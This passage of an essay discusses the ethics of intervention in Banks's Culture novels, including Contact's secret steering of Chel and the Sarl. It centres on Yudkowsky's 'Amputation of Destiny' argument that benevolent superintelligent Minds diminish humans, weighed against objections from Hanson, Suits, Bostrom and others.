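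Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) and Publishers Weekly's *LOOK TO WINDWARD* both put the death toll at five billion. Banks said "millions" in an interview, but he was probably speaking loosely, because the plot depends on the larger figure. The war's dead cannot enter the Chelgrian heaven until an equal number of the enemy have died, and a group of Chelgrians sends Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, to destroy the Mind that runs the Orbital of Masaq'.

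Contact's excuse for its failure on Chel is that it wasn't used to dealing with predators. Banks offers a less flattering explanation in *Look to Windward* (2000). Once Contact's agents could almost guarantee success, they began to take pride in using as few resources as possible, and on Chel they carried this too far. He accepts that the Chelgrians' unusual nature isn't a good enough excuse.

Roberts asked Banks whether Chel showed that the statistical approach was flawed. Banks said it showed only that nobody gets it right every time. The Culture admits its mistake and updates its figures, which makes later interventions more cautious. That will help the next society, though not Chel. Relying on averages is also risky. If ninety-nine interventions each save a few million lives and the hundredth kills five billion, the record will look excellent until the hundredth, and Contact can't know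 how many such disasters lie ahead.

The Culture's remorse has limits. After the plot against Masaq' fails, it sends an artificial assassin after a Chelgrian killer who took part. Jacobs points out that the assassin tortures him to death, though there are no witnesses to frighten, and stays for a while to look at the body. Jacobs wonders whether something has gone wrong inside Special Circumstances.

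### Mentors who have mentors

In *Matter*, weaker civilisations receive help through a chain of superiors. The Sarl, a feudal people just beginning to industrialise, live on one level of an artificial planet made of nested shells. They are clients of a species called the Oct. It Doesn't Have To Be Right… (2008) explains that the Nariscene mentor the Oct, and that the Morthanveld, who rival the Culture in power, mentor the Nariscene.

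This arrangement fails to protect the Sarl. The Oct secretly support an adviser who murders the Sarl king, because they want something buried in an ancient city on the level below. None of the greater powers notices in time, perhaps because each leaves the Sarl to a power closer to them. Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (33)*, calls the novel a meditation on how civilisations in contact are necessarily trapped in a hierarchy, and none of these peoples moves up a rank during the book.

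The events of *Matter* also cast doubt on the promise not to take away a society's best people. The dead king's daughter, Djan Seriy Anaplian, works for Special Circumstances, which "talent-spotted" her as a teenager, according to Strange Horizons. Losing one person hardly drains a whole people, and the Sarl give women so little power that she could never have used her abilities fully at home. But Contact has plainly made an exception for someone it found useful. It makes another at the end, when it sets up Holse, a shrewd and likeable servant, as a political leader. Jacobs notes that nobody pretends Holse is especially devoted to the common good. The Sarl will probably be better governed than before, but the Culture chose their leader for them.

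### The rule against helping

*Star Trek*'s Prime Directive would have prevented nearly all of this, since it bars interference with any civilisation that has not yet built a faster-than-light "warp" engine. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath says Contact follows exactly the opposite principle, interfering as widely as it can so that the good guys win. He thinks most readers will side with Contact. It seems callous to stand by when a dictatorship and a democracy are at war on a primitive world and a visitor could easily decide the outcome.

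Chel is probably the best argument for not intervening. Well-meaning outsiders can misjudge a society badly, and the people who live there suffer for it. A flat ban on interference also restrains visitors who would otherwise justify whatever they already wanted to do. But it gives great weight to whether a development is natural, and people suffer just as much from a plague that arose locally. *Star Trek*'s captains often break their rule against interference when following it would mean watching a people die, and viewers usually want them to.

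A guardian could also introduce itself, offer its knowledge and leave if refused. No guardian in these five stories properly tries this. Li suggests one reason in his speech aboard the *Arbitrary*. He says Earth's people expect visitors from space to be capitalists or imperialists, and would laugh at a society that arrived preaching equality. He may be right, but they would still have heard the offer.

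### Is Contact copying the Culture?

Heath has a more general explanation of why Contact can't leave others alone. For most of history, he argues, a way of life spread because it helped a society to function. People imitated the Romans because Roman institutions had sustained a great empire. Once technology has dealt with scarcity and crime, a culture no longer has to help society function. The cultures that win will be those best at spreading, just as a chain letter survives because it gets people to copy it, whatever its content.

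The Culture spreads partly because its life of pleasure is attractive, and Contact carries its values to societies that have not asked for them. Heath thinks the Culture's citizens need Contact to do this, because when people can choose almost everything about their lives, no choice seems to matter much, and bringing freedom to others gives them a purpose. He concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself". He compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, except that the Culture sincerely believes it is only there to help.

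*Use of Weapons* gives Heath some good evidence. Beychae, an elderly politician, warns Zakalwe that the Culture may be less disinterested than it claims. It wants everyone to recognise that machines can be conscious, and he suspects it also wants machines to run every civilisation. Contact works against "carbon fascists", who hold that only human experience has value in itself. Jacobs similarly argues that the Culture judges others mainly by how close they are to its own values, and he likens its foreign policy to that of George W. Bush. The comparison would have annoyed Banks, who had destroyed his passport and posted it to Downing Street in protest at the invasion of Iraq. He replied that the Culture isn't after oil, markets or control, and wants nothing for itself except some peace of mind, though Heath could fairly answer that peace of mind is the benefit he meant.

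Still, Heath claims too much when he writes that the Culture turns every society it meets into another copy of itself. The Culture leaves Earth alone and turns away most would-be immigrants, which would be odd if its only purpose were to spread. In his essay, Banks considers machines that fill the universe with copies of themselves, and says that the Culture's AIs would find the idea mad and, worse, boring, because they like the galaxy for its variety.

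A more limited version of the argument is harder to answer. Contact can't help a society to fulfil its potential without some notion of a good society, and it gets that notion from the Culture. Banks half admits this when he calls the Culture's policy benign and adds "it would claim". Contact may be happy for the Chelgrians to keep their music and manners, so long as they give up caste. If caste is unjust, as it may well be, opposing it is more than self-advertisement. The sociologist Werner Binder argues in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* (2020) that liberal societies have their own sacred symbols, which can inspire an almost religious devotion. If so, Contact's agents might be acting out of real conviction rather than to fill an emptiness.

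The Culture's wish to feel useful doesn't make its help worthless. A teacher who loves being needed may teach very well, but she has a reason not to notice when her pupils no longer need her. The Culture has a similar reason to keep finding societies in need of improvement.

### Raising societies but not people

Contact talks about the potential of other peoples, but hardly anyone in the Culture worries about the potential of its own people. Zakalwe, an outsider, can see why. Drones and Minds are so much better at everything that there is little point in breeding people for greater strength or intelligence, and only pleasure is worth improving.

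A society that Contact helped to develop fully would presumably end up in much the same position, comfortable but far below the machines that looked after it. If Beychae is right about what the Culture wants, this is the result it intends. The Sarl would have exchanged a king and three layers of alien mentors for a much kinder superior, but their descendants would be no closer than Gurgeh is to being the machines' equals.

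Banks may not have seen any contradiction here. He writes of a civilisation's potential "as a whole", and he considers the machines as much a part of the civilisation as the people. A society that produces Minds has grown enormously, even if most of its humans haven't. Whether that should satisfy the humans depends on whether they can see the Minds as their own people's achievement, as parents might see very gifted children, or only as their managers.

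### Growth steered in secret

A people's progress can still be their own when outsiders have influenced it. Most societies have learned a great deal from their neighbours, and nobody thinks less of a country for using a borrowed alphabet. But borrowers generally know that they are borrowing, so they can compare the foreign idea with the local one, change it, and drop it if it works badly. The Chelgrians couldn't do any of this with Contact's help, because they believed that their movement for equality was entirely home-grown.

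People can gain real abilities from secret help. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle may keep a hand on the saddle after telling her he has let go, but if she keeps riding when he does let go, she can ride. Haspidus has grown in this sense, because it keeps going without Vosill. It is unclear whether Azad and the Sarl have, since their stories end before we can tell whether they can manage alone.

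A girl learning to ride will probably laugh when she finds out that someone was holding the saddle. The Chelgrians did not laugh when the Culture confessed that it had helped to cause their war, but the confession did stop the fighting. Each side had blamed the other, and once they knew about Contact's part they had much less reason to continue. The information might have been more useful to them at the start, when they could still have asked Contact to leave.

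## Does a kind superior mind diminish the people it cares for?

The Chelgrians would have had good reason to ask Contact to leave. Yudkowsky argues that people have some reason to want the Minds gone even if no Mind ever deceives, steers or hurts anyone, because he thinks people lose something by living beside such capable beings.

Yudkowsky published *Amputation of Destiny* on 29 December 2008, before the last two Culture novels came out, so he couldn't take account of what Banks later wrote about Subliming in *The Hydrogen Sonata*. He criticizes the Culture as an admirer. He considers it the utopia that other writers have to beat, and he thinks *The Player of Games* achieves greatness. He also wants human beings to become far more intelligent. Many of his readers wanted the same, and he expected them to hear any criticism of superior minds as a betrayal. He spends much of the essay arguing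 with an imaginary reader who does.

### An extra lion

Yudkowsky sees a simpler form of the Culture's main fault in C. S. Lewis's children's novel *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* (1950). Four English children arrive in Narnia, which the White Witch has kept in winter for a hundred years. Aslan, a talking lion, returns after a long absence, gathers an army and destroys the Witch. The children become kings and queens, but Yudkowsky can't see what Aslan needed them for. He writes that Aslan was already leading the army before they arrived and that they are "just along for the ride".

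Yudkowsky would fix Lewis's story by removing Aslan. The children could then lead the armies themselves, and nobody would have to explain why a powerful and kind lion had left the Narnians to suffer for a century. Lewis wrote the book as a Christian parable, and Yudkowsky thinks Christianity has the same difficulty.

This is a little unfair to Lewis. In the novel, a prophecy requires four humans to sit on Narnia's thrones. Peter, the eldest boy, commands the army while Aslan is elsewhere, and his brother Edmund breaks the wand the Witch has been using to turn soldiers to stone. But another scene supports Yudkowsky better than anything he mentions. When a wolf attacks Peter's sisters, Aslan's followers rush to help, and Aslan orders them back so that Peter can prove himself. Peter is frightened and in real danger, and he kills the wolf himself, but he gets the chance to be brave only because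 Aslan, who is much stronger, chooses not to step in.

A father does much the same when he lets his daughter struggle with her shoelaces, and nobody thinks he is diminishing her. But she will soon tie her shoes without anyone's permission, and in twenty years she may be better than he is at most things. Peter will never become Aslan's equal, however long he reigns.

### The argument in five steps

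Yudkowsky does not set his argument out formally, but a reader can rebuild it like this:

1. People with human emotions need their efforts to matter. Safety and amusement aren't enough for them, because they also want to be of use and to have a hand in what happens next.
2. Beside a Mind, whatever a person does, the Mind could do better and faster.
3. A person therefore has a part in important events only because the Minds leave it open. They grant the role, and nobody needs that person to fill it.
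4. Kindness doesn't change this. A kind Mind can leave more roles open, or invent some, but a role invented to make people feel needed doesn't satisfy the need.
5. So people lose something by living beside Minds, even if the Minds care for them perfectly.

Yudkowsky takes the first step largely from Banks's remark about the urge not to feel useless. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". If people didn't care about being useful, the Minds' superiority would do them no harm, and if the Minds really depended on people, that need would be met.

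The man who built cable cars on Masaq' illustrates the third step. He worked hard, fought off his opponents and left something behind. But the Mind that runs the Orbital could have built the whole line itself, and he had work to do only because it refused.

In the fourth step, Yudkowsky criticises Banks's own remedy, Contact's good works. He dismisses the jobs that humans do there as "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform better in an instant. He also thinks a civilisation shouldn't make rescuing people its purpose. Rescues should be finished as fast as possible, and a society that lives for them will have no purpose left when nobody needs rescuing. Banks called good works the Culture's sole justification for its pleasant life. Yudkowsky replies that a good enough life needs no justification, and that the Culture ought to change its way of life if it falls short of that.

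Yudkowsky tends to equate being needed with being what he calls a "main character", but a night nurse is needed at every shift and has no influence on history. Few people have ever been main characters in history, so the Minds can't have taken that status from most of the Culture's citizens individually. They could have taken it from humanity as a whole, which seems to be what he mainly means, since he writes of "we" staying on as the main characters in the story of intelligent life. On that reading, a person could have a useful job and good friends and still belong to a species whose future somebody else decides.

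### Why difficulty matters

The first step of the argument needs more support than a line from a novel, and Yudkowsky had been trying to provide it in the preceding days. The essay belongs to his Fun Theory series, which is about what would make a good future worth living in. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists it between a post about how to tell whether a computation is a person and one about the strain of living among too many people. Yudkowsky is tackling an old problem in the series. Writers have found it much easier to describe a society without misery than one that a reader would like to join.

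Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (2008) starts from the common prediction that machines will one day do all the work while people play computer games. A good game contains tasks that take effort, so someone will presumably write programs to help players past the difficult parts. Then one programmer will be making the game harder while another makes it easier, and if the second one wins completely, the player will stare forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that people should get rid of low-quality work to make room for better work, rather than try to abolish effort.

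By this standard the Culture half succeeds. Its machines have taken over the drudgery, but the remaining challenges are mostly games, and Yudkowsky complains that these have no lasting consequences in the players' lives. Gurgeh does play one game that brings down an empire, but he doesn't know he was sent to bring it down.

"Living By Your Own Strength", another post in the series, is about where people's abilities come from. Yudkowsky summarises it in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a digest of the series for writers and futurists. He writes that hunter-gatherers made their own bows and flutes and played their own music, whereas imagined utopias tend to offer people more and more buttons that do less and less comprehensible things. He would rather ask what the inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build, and he thinks a good future should make them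 more formidable as they get older. The Culture's drug glands and self-healing bodies make its citizens very hard to kill, but most of them probably understand the glands no better than a modern driver understands the chips in her car.

Yudkowsky argues in *High Challenge* that a race between robot cars is a purer contest between their designers than a running race is between runners, because no runner designed her own legs. When readers objected that the designers hadn't designed their own brains either, he replied that he had said "purer", not "pure". In his view, a person's strength can be more or less her own, and she makes it more so by understanding and rebuilding it. A guardian that simply handed out greater intelligence might therefore not satisfy him, because he would want people to take part in their own improvement.

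These posts also help to explain why a Mind can't solve the problem by offering help that people are free to refuse. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, a challenge feels less real when there is a way round it, even to people who refuse to take it. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a proof may not want the Hub's version, but knowing that she could have it within hours may still make her own work feel less real.

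### The test

Yudkowsky asks whether the presence of superior minds is itself a loss, apart from anything else that is wrong with the Culture. He has readers compare two lives that differ only in whether Minds are present. Both offer the Culture's technology, health, wealth, freedom and lifespan. Both also let you keep growing more intelligent, since Yudkowsky agrees with those who would hate to spend four centuries with the same IQ. If you would prefer the life without Minds, you must consider their presence a drawback.

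Yudkowsky imagines a reader who protests that the question is silly, because nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth that depends on them. He replies that if this is the only reason to keep the Minds, they are a necessary evil, which is more than the reader meant to admit. The reply is partly a debating trick, but the logic is sound. People could be right to keep the Minds and still wish they could have the wealth without them, just as a patient can be right to take a drug that makes her sick and still wish for one that doesn't.

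He first asks about taking Minds out of the Culture, and later asks whether people who already had health, long life and the promise of growth would want new superintelligences created near them. The second question is fairer because Minds in the novels are persons, with friends, projects and a sense of humour. A reader may be unwilling to wish them away, but she wrongs nobody by preferring that they not be made.

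Yudkowsky claims only that the test shows what people prefer. He believes we can build the future only from our own preferences, so he considers a preference for a world without Minds highly informative, though not conclusive. This makes his argument more open to dispute than its confident tone suggests. If someone thinks it over carefully and still wants Minds for neighbours, Yudkowsky can't point to an error they have made, and he doesn't say how many people would choose either way.

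### What he does not conclude

Yudkowsky concludes only that people alive now might prefer, given the choice, to remain the main characters for the time being. His imaginary reader keeps mistaking this for a much stronger claim, which Yudkowsky spends several paragraphs rejecting.

He cares whether superior minds share our "playing field", meaning the setting in which people try to achieve things and compare themselves with others. The best chess player in a village can live happily in the same world as the grandmasters, but she might feel differently if one of them joined her club. He does not say that people can't bear the mere existence of their superiors. He believes reality is so vast that far more impressive minds than his must already exist somewhere, and anyone who was going to be crushed by that thought could have been already. Nor does he say that nobody should ever create minds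 greater than human ones, or that people should keep such minds locked up or enslaved. He expects humans to grow into them.

The reader also accuses Yudkowsky of repeating what opponents of human enhancement always say about the loss of meaning. He answers that a true statement stays true even when a fool makes it. He shares a worry with those opponents, but they want people to remain as they are, while he wants people to catch up.

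Yudkowsky thinks the main problem with the Minds would remain even if they were forbidden to secretly use people as pawns, a reform that a fan of the novels might propose and that he wouldn't oppose. In this respect, his criticism goes further than most objections to the Overlords or to Brin's patrons, which a guardian could largely answer by being honest and asking for nothing.

### What he would do instead

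Yudkowsky suggests avoiding the loss either by keeping superintelligences off the humans' playing field or by giving human-level people a different emotional makeup, so that being unnecessary doesn't trouble them.

The second suggestion sounds alarmingly like the surgery Williamson's humanoids perform on people who won't adjust, but in the essay Yudkowsky raises it mainly for people who don't exist yet and doesn't propose operating on anyone already living. Even so, he warns in *31 Laws of Fun* that tampering with minds is far more fraught than tampering with bodies or surroundings, and he advises people to see what they can do with the surroundings first. That advice favours keeping the superior minds at a distance.

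Meanwhile, he wants existing people to become more intelligent at what he calls a "eudaimonic" rate, from the Greek word for flourishing, meaning a rate that is good for them. As a rough guide, *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that people should gain intelligence quickly enough to make new sense of their old experiences, but slowly enough to absorb the change. Clarke's children, who go from bad dreams to moving planets within a few years, change far too quickly by this standard.

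Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking why humans should wait if the galaxy will contain Minds in the end. He replies that the order matters to those who are here first. Humans could grow up, decide together what sort of galaxy they wanted, and then create people who were powerful Minds from birth, without anyone being pushed aside. The reader objects that this shows too much concern for six billion "squishy things" when there is so much future to consider. Yudkowsky answers that he wants the future to continue as it begins, so it had better begin with concern for the living.

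Someone still has to keep people safe while they grow, and he would give this work to a superintelligence with no conscious experience. One of his reasons is technical. A very powerful machine that tried to predict human beings might model them in such detail that the models were themselves conscious. To prevent this, its designers would need a reliable way to tell that a computation was definitely not a person. He thought a machine that was not itself a person would probably be easier to build, though he admitted some confusion about the whole subject. His other reason is moral, since no one can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious being.

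The phrase in his title comes from this part of the essay. Yudkowsky hoped to help build a superintelligence, but he writes that he won't, on his own authority, create a conscious one that might already count as humanity's successor. He thinks it would be too great a harm "to amputate someone else's destiny". The guilty party in his metaphor is therefore whoever decides to build a Mind before everyone else has had a say, rather than the Mind itself, which didn't choose to exist.

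A machine without experiences could still do everything better than people can, so the second step of the argument applies to it as much as to a Mind. It would have no story of its own to overshadow people's stories, but that might not comfort a bridge-builder whose bridges it could instantly improve. So the remedy works only if the machine also leaves most things alone. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, because *31 Laws of Fun* describes the AIs he has in mind as "neither sentient nor meddlesome". The same list suggests that a good world might run on stable rules, chosen well at the start and the same for everyone, without anybody adjusting individual lives.

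Such a guardian would be more like a sound constitution or a mild climate than a parent or pet owner. People would rely on it every day without feeling that it had taken their place. It would keep them alive but otherwise leave them to raise themselves, whereas Brin's patrons raise their charges. The argument would lose its force as people caught up with the guardian.

### Later versions

Yudkowsky restated the argument four weeks later as the fourteenth of his 31 laws. Here he bases it on the claim that most people don't like being overshadowed. He is also slightly more cautious, writing that gods who take over the leading role are undesirable in fiction and "probably in real life". He adds that novelists can't solve this by changing people's emotions, because their readers will still have ordinary ones. Some of what is wrong with Narnia and the Culture may therefore be a problem only for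 storytellers.

*31 Laws of Fun* also connects the Minds with the competition people already face. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where most people had a chance of being the best at something. Now each person competes with billions, and the media report on the richest and most beautiful of them as if they lived next door. If this harms people, superior minds would make the harm worse, and people could learn something about it before any Mind exists.

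Nate Soares, an AI researcher who has long worked with Yudkowsky, linked to the essay in 2022 when he set out his own hopes for the future. He also estimated how the future would go if humans never built a superintelligence and no aliens interfered. He gave roughly a two in three chance of what he calls a "weak utopia", which is at least as good as a galaxy full of glorious, merely human civilisations, but only about a one in seven chance of realising nearly all the value the future could hold. He thinks giving up superintelligence permanently would probably make the future worse by orders of magnitude.

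Soares thinks we can need a superintelligence for some things and still do others ourselves. It might put up some guardrails and return many choices to ordinary humans, including what stranger minds to build or become. This is close to Yudkowsky's plan, but Soares is warmer towards conscious machines. He looks forward to having them as friends and partners in exploring the galaxy, and hardly seems to worry that they will overshadow anyone.

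Yudkowsky may have become less insistent on this point. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, he described a valuable future as one with "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". The Culture would easily fit that description, even with its Minds. But one phrase from an interview is weak evidence that he changed his view, and he was explaining what would make the future worth having at all, which is a lower standard than the one he applied to Banks.

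*Varieties of Doom* (2025), a long essay that sorts fears about AI into seven layers, quotes the interview. The outermost layer is "existential ennui", which closely resembles the amputation of destiny. *Varieties of Doom* describes a generous machine that paints, composes, governs and commands armies better than anyone in history. People would still wallow in their own inferiority, and they might also be lonely, because their friends would rather spend time with the machine. The point about loneliness adds to Yudkowsky's essay, which is about work and history and says little about friendship. A retired engineer who has lost her profession can still be needed by her husband, but perhaps not if he prefers the Hub's company.

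*Varieties of Doom* illustrates one solution with *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella in which a superintelligence called CelestAI moves people into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. Instead of acting as everyone's companion itself, CelestAI creates new friends for each person, who are conscious beings of about that person's own level. The essay suggests that this is because people barely tolerate genius, and manage to do so by knowing that the geniuses are somewhere else, such as a distant laboratory. CelestAI in effect avoids competing with people by staying out of sight. According to the essay, this would probably work, in that people would forget what lay underneath, but elaborate games in such a future would largely serve to distract them from having no "independent destiny" outside the machine's care.

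Yudkowsky would presumably count those games among the invented roles that don't satisfy the need. He is right if people need to be useful, because no illusion can meet that need, and they will be worse off without ever knowing it. If they only need to feel useful, a good enough illusion will do. The wording supports both readings, since Banks's phrase is about feeling useless and Yudkowsky's is about being needed.

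The two writers disagree more openly about being steered. Yudkowsky holds that people should make their own destinies and not be the pawns of more powerful gods. *Varieties of Doom* answers that physics already steers everyone, settling each choice before anybody is aware of making it. It argues that people are inconsistent if they accept every constraint from atoms and brain cells but call any constraint from a higher mind an abomination. It agrees that feeling coerced is awful, but holds that the feeling, rather than the steering itself, is the thing to avoid, and doesn't treat a sense of independent will as necessary to a valuable life.

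Most people would probably say that something was wrong with Contact's treatment of the Chelgrians even before the shooting started, although the Chelgrians believed that their movement was their own and felt no coercion. Unlike the laws of physics, Contact had a plan for Chel and could have considered objections and changed it, so it makes sense to say that it should have asked the Chelgrians.

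## How well does the argument stand up to objections?

Most of Yudkowsky's readers looked forward to superior minds, and many argued with him in the comments under *Amputation of Destiny*. Philosophers have discussed much of the same material when writing about games and about a future in which machines do all the work, usually without mentioning the Culture.

### Is it only a matter of taste?

The economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was simply stating his intuitions, which seemed to differ a good deal from those of the blog's other readers and probably even more from those of humanity at large. Hanson saw little evidence that Yudkowsky had reached them by thinking harder than everyone else. He asked what the point of hearing someone's "wish lists" was, and suggested that Yudkowsky engage with moral philosophy instead.

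Yudkowsky replied that he had explained what bothered him about the Minds and had offered Narnia as a simpler case of it. He saw this as a question of terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and he didn't know how to argue about those except by sharing the mental images that bring out a preference. There isn't much else to say when somebody asks why you don't find something fun. Some people turn away from life extension, or even from life itself, because they can't imagine any future in which they would be happy, and he also had the practical aim of preventing that.

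Yudkowsky's method is respectable, since moral philosophers also test their principles against imagined cases. But a philosopher who relies on an intuition ought to check whether other people share it, and some of his readers didn't. One said he would definitely want new superintelligences nearby, if only for the diversity. This reader didn't expect to be a main character anyway and was content as long as the story went on. Another suggested that growing up with science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism might have given Yudkowsky unusual values.

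Hanson later made a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he objects that futurists imagine fantastic technology alongside values much like their own, although hardly anyone held those values a few centuries ago. People of other times might have asked how a utopia would provide honour or countless descendants. The wish to play the leading part in history may also belong to particular times and places. It is probably more common among ambitious people whose society admires founders and discoverers than among medieval nuns.

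Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to people who share his preference. They have a fair complaint against anyone who builds Minds without asking them, but it doesn't follow that Minds would be bad for everybody. His first step, that people need their efforts to matter, is a psychological claim that evidence could support or weaken.

### Betters near and far

Nearly everyone knows somebody better than they are at what they do best, and most people put up with it. One commenter added that about 90 per cent of humanity already believes in all-powerful beings who look after its welfare. Believers don't usually complain that God has taken the leading role, and many say their faith gives their lives purpose.

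Yudkowsky answers that superiors do harm only if they are on the same playing field as the people they surpass. This would be empty if "playing field" just meant wherever superiority happens to hurt, but it can mean that the superior is available to do those people's work. The best surgeon in a country can operate on only a few patients a day, so a small town still needs its own surgeon, who may be fairly ordinary. The Hub of an Orbital can talk to billions of people at once and is never too busy. Brilliant aliens in another galaxy can't do anyone's job, and God, on most accounts, leaves people to do their own work.

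Another reader thought that economics would keep people useful even beside a Mind, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a person can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to make a widget. If the Mind splits its year equally between the two products and the person makes a widget, together they make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets.

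A third reader, who supplied these figures, pointed out that the argument works if the number of Minds is fixed. If the resources that support the person could build a second Mind instead, two Minds would make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. In the Culture, nobody has to choose between people and Minds because matter and energy are practically free, but that also means nobody would miss the 501st widget.

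A defender of Banks objected that Minds don't overshadow anyone, because people make friends with them and every conscious being in the Culture has equal status. That would reassure someone who feared contempt, but not someone who wants to be of use, since a person can have equal status with a Mind and still have nothing to do that the Mind couldn't do sooner. So nearness does matter, mainly because a nearby Mind is always free to help. A nearby Mind that limited its help would leave people much more to do.

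### The composer and the Hub

Banks raised the problem in *Look to Windward*, eight years before Yudkowsky's essay. The celebrated Chelgrian composer Ziller lives on the Orbital of Masaq', whose Hub can write music like his. In a conversation quoted on Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, Ziller asks the Hub's avatar what the point is of his writing a symphony, or of anyone writing anything.

The avatar answers that Ziller would have the feeling of achievement. Ziller tells it to ignore that and think of the audience. The avatar says the listeners would know that one of their own species had written the piece. Ziller asks it to suppose that nobody told them, or that they didn't care. The avatar replies that if nobody told them, someone is concealing information and the comparison is incomplete. If they don't care, it says, they are unlike any group of humans it has ever met.

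The avatar then advises Ziller to think like a mountain climber. Some people spend days in cold and pain climbing to a summit, then find a party picnicking there that has just flown up. Ziller says he would be pretty annoyed. The avatar agrees that it's rude to land while others are still struggling up, and thinks the picnickers should share their food and show some respect. But it adds that the climbers could have flown too if they had only wanted the view, and says "It is the struggle that they crave."

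This is probably the best answer to Yudkowsky in the novels, although a Mind has an obvious interest in giving it. But the remark about manners concedes that the picnic takes something away from the climbers, since otherwise landing would not be rude. People in the Culture apparently try to keep aircraft off a summit while others are climbing it, which is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's proposal to keep superintelligences off the playing field.

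### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits's theory in *The Grasshopper* (2005, first published in 1978) explains why the climbers needn't mind. Suits thought that all games have something in common, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had denied, and defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

His longer definition has four parts. A player tries to bring about some state of affairs, uses only the means the rules permit, follows rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and accepts those rules only because they make the activity possible. The Marginalian (2026) quotes his distinction between two kinds of goal. You can describe the "prelusory" goal without mentioning the game, such as a ball lying in a hole or a person standing on a summit. The "lusory" goal is winning, which makes sense only within the game.

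A Mind can always reach the prelusory goal faster, by dropping the ball into the hole or setting the climber down on the summit. But it can't win the climber's game for her, because carrying her up would break the rule that makes it a climb. Yudkowsky's second step, that the Mind could do whatever a person does better and faster, fails for games because a faster way of reaching the goal may not count as playing the game.

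Suits thought that games were central to any utopia. In a passage that Heath quotes, Suits imagines a culture based on plenty, whose main institutions would foster sport and other games instead of managing scarcity. Heath thinks life in the Culture is very much like this, and that it isn't enough. In his view, hobbies are fun but frivolous because they are optional, and nothing would change if you stopped.

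Liam Mitchell complains that scholars of games quote Suits's short definition and ignore the rest of the book, which includes a doubt much like Heath's. The Grasshopper, the insect from Aesop's fable and the book's main speaker, comes to fear that most people would not think their lives worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

The trouble with hobbies can't be only that they are optional, because marriage and parenthood are optional too. Marriage and parenthood matter because other people would be much worse off if you stopped being a spouse or parent, whereas hardly anyone else is worse off when a climber gives up climbing.

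Other pursuits lose their point if they become games. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman's essay on his dread of human redundancy, gives the examples of mathematicians and polar explorers, whose discoveries are a scarce resource: "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again." The second person to climb a mountain still has the full experience of climbing it, but the second person to prove a theorem hasn't discovered anything, even if they enjoy the struggle, as students do every year. The Hub's answer to Ziller works for things people do for their own sake, but much less well for someone who wants to add to what the world already has.

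### A woman who writes quartets

Suppose a woman on Masaq' writes good string quartets, each of which takes her about a year. The Hub could write a better one in a few seconds.

Yudkowsky could say that the composer has lost a great deal. She wants the players to need her next piece, but they can have any quartet they like, including one in her own style with the weak endings fixed. When she gets stuck on a slow movement, she knows she could ask for the answer, and being stuck begins to feel a little silly. If the players keep coming back to her, she may wonder whether they are only being kind.

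Suits would tell her that writing the piece herself is one of the rules of her activity, and that a better quartet from the Hub doesn't spoil hers, just as forklifts don't spoil weightlifting. Her listeners may also have good reasons to prefer her work. In an essay that Art Style Magazine (2026) introduces, Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that human art is hard to produce, so it signals traits such as intelligence and creativity. AI makes art easy to produce and weakens the signal. If he is right, the Hub isn't merely flattering her when it claims that audiences care who wrote a piece. But she then has a new worry, because her quartet is evidence of her talent only if listeners can tell that she had no help.

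They also have reasons to listen that don't depend on her. The pianist Anna Goldsworthy, in *The threat and promise of AI*, describes music as a manufacturer of problems. It builds tension and releases it, as when a dominant seventh chord resolves, and she thinks this may give people a fairly safe place to confront their demons. A Mind's quartet could do all of this for a listener, presumably better.

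How much the woman has lost depends on what she wanted. If she loves the work itself, she has lost very little. If she is writing something for her brother's funeral, the Hub isn't a serious rival, because the mourners don't want the finest quartet available. But if she hopes to change the string quartet as Haydn did, she probably won't be able to.

This loss can matter even though very few composers ever had a realistic chance of becoming another Haydn. A student who knows that she will never be Haydn can still care that the next one will be somebody like her, with the same kind of ears and brain. She loses that if a Mind takes over the tradition. Nothing in Suits's theory or the Hub's speech makes up for this, the loss closest to what Yudkowsky meant by destiny.

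### Calling the plumber

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had confused means with ends. The commenter wrote that we want responsibility for our deepest goals, but when the tap breaks we call a plumber "instead of contemplating our self-reliance". The commenter admitted to contemplating it anyway, and called this a psychological mess-up.

The composer has always relied on other people's work. She didn't make the violins or the paper, and her quartets are no worse for it. If the Hub copies out the players' parts, she gains an afternoon for composing. It is a mistake to count every lost chore as a lost piece of life, and Yudkowsky sometimes comes close to making it when he writes fondly of hunter-gatherers who made their own flutes.

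But handing over everything is different from handing over a leaking tap. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "post-instrumentality" for the condition in which nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he thinks that an "exoskeleton of instrumental necessities" gives our present lives their structure. People who have to earn a living, cook and keep fit don't need to ask every morning what to do.

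Some of the things people value for their own sake also consist largely of means to other ends. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* uses parenting as the test case. A father may say that he loves spending time with his daughter, but he spends much of that time feeding, washing, comforting and teaching her. If a machine did all of these better, he would have to work out what was left for him to do, and whether it was selfish to insist on doing any of them himself.

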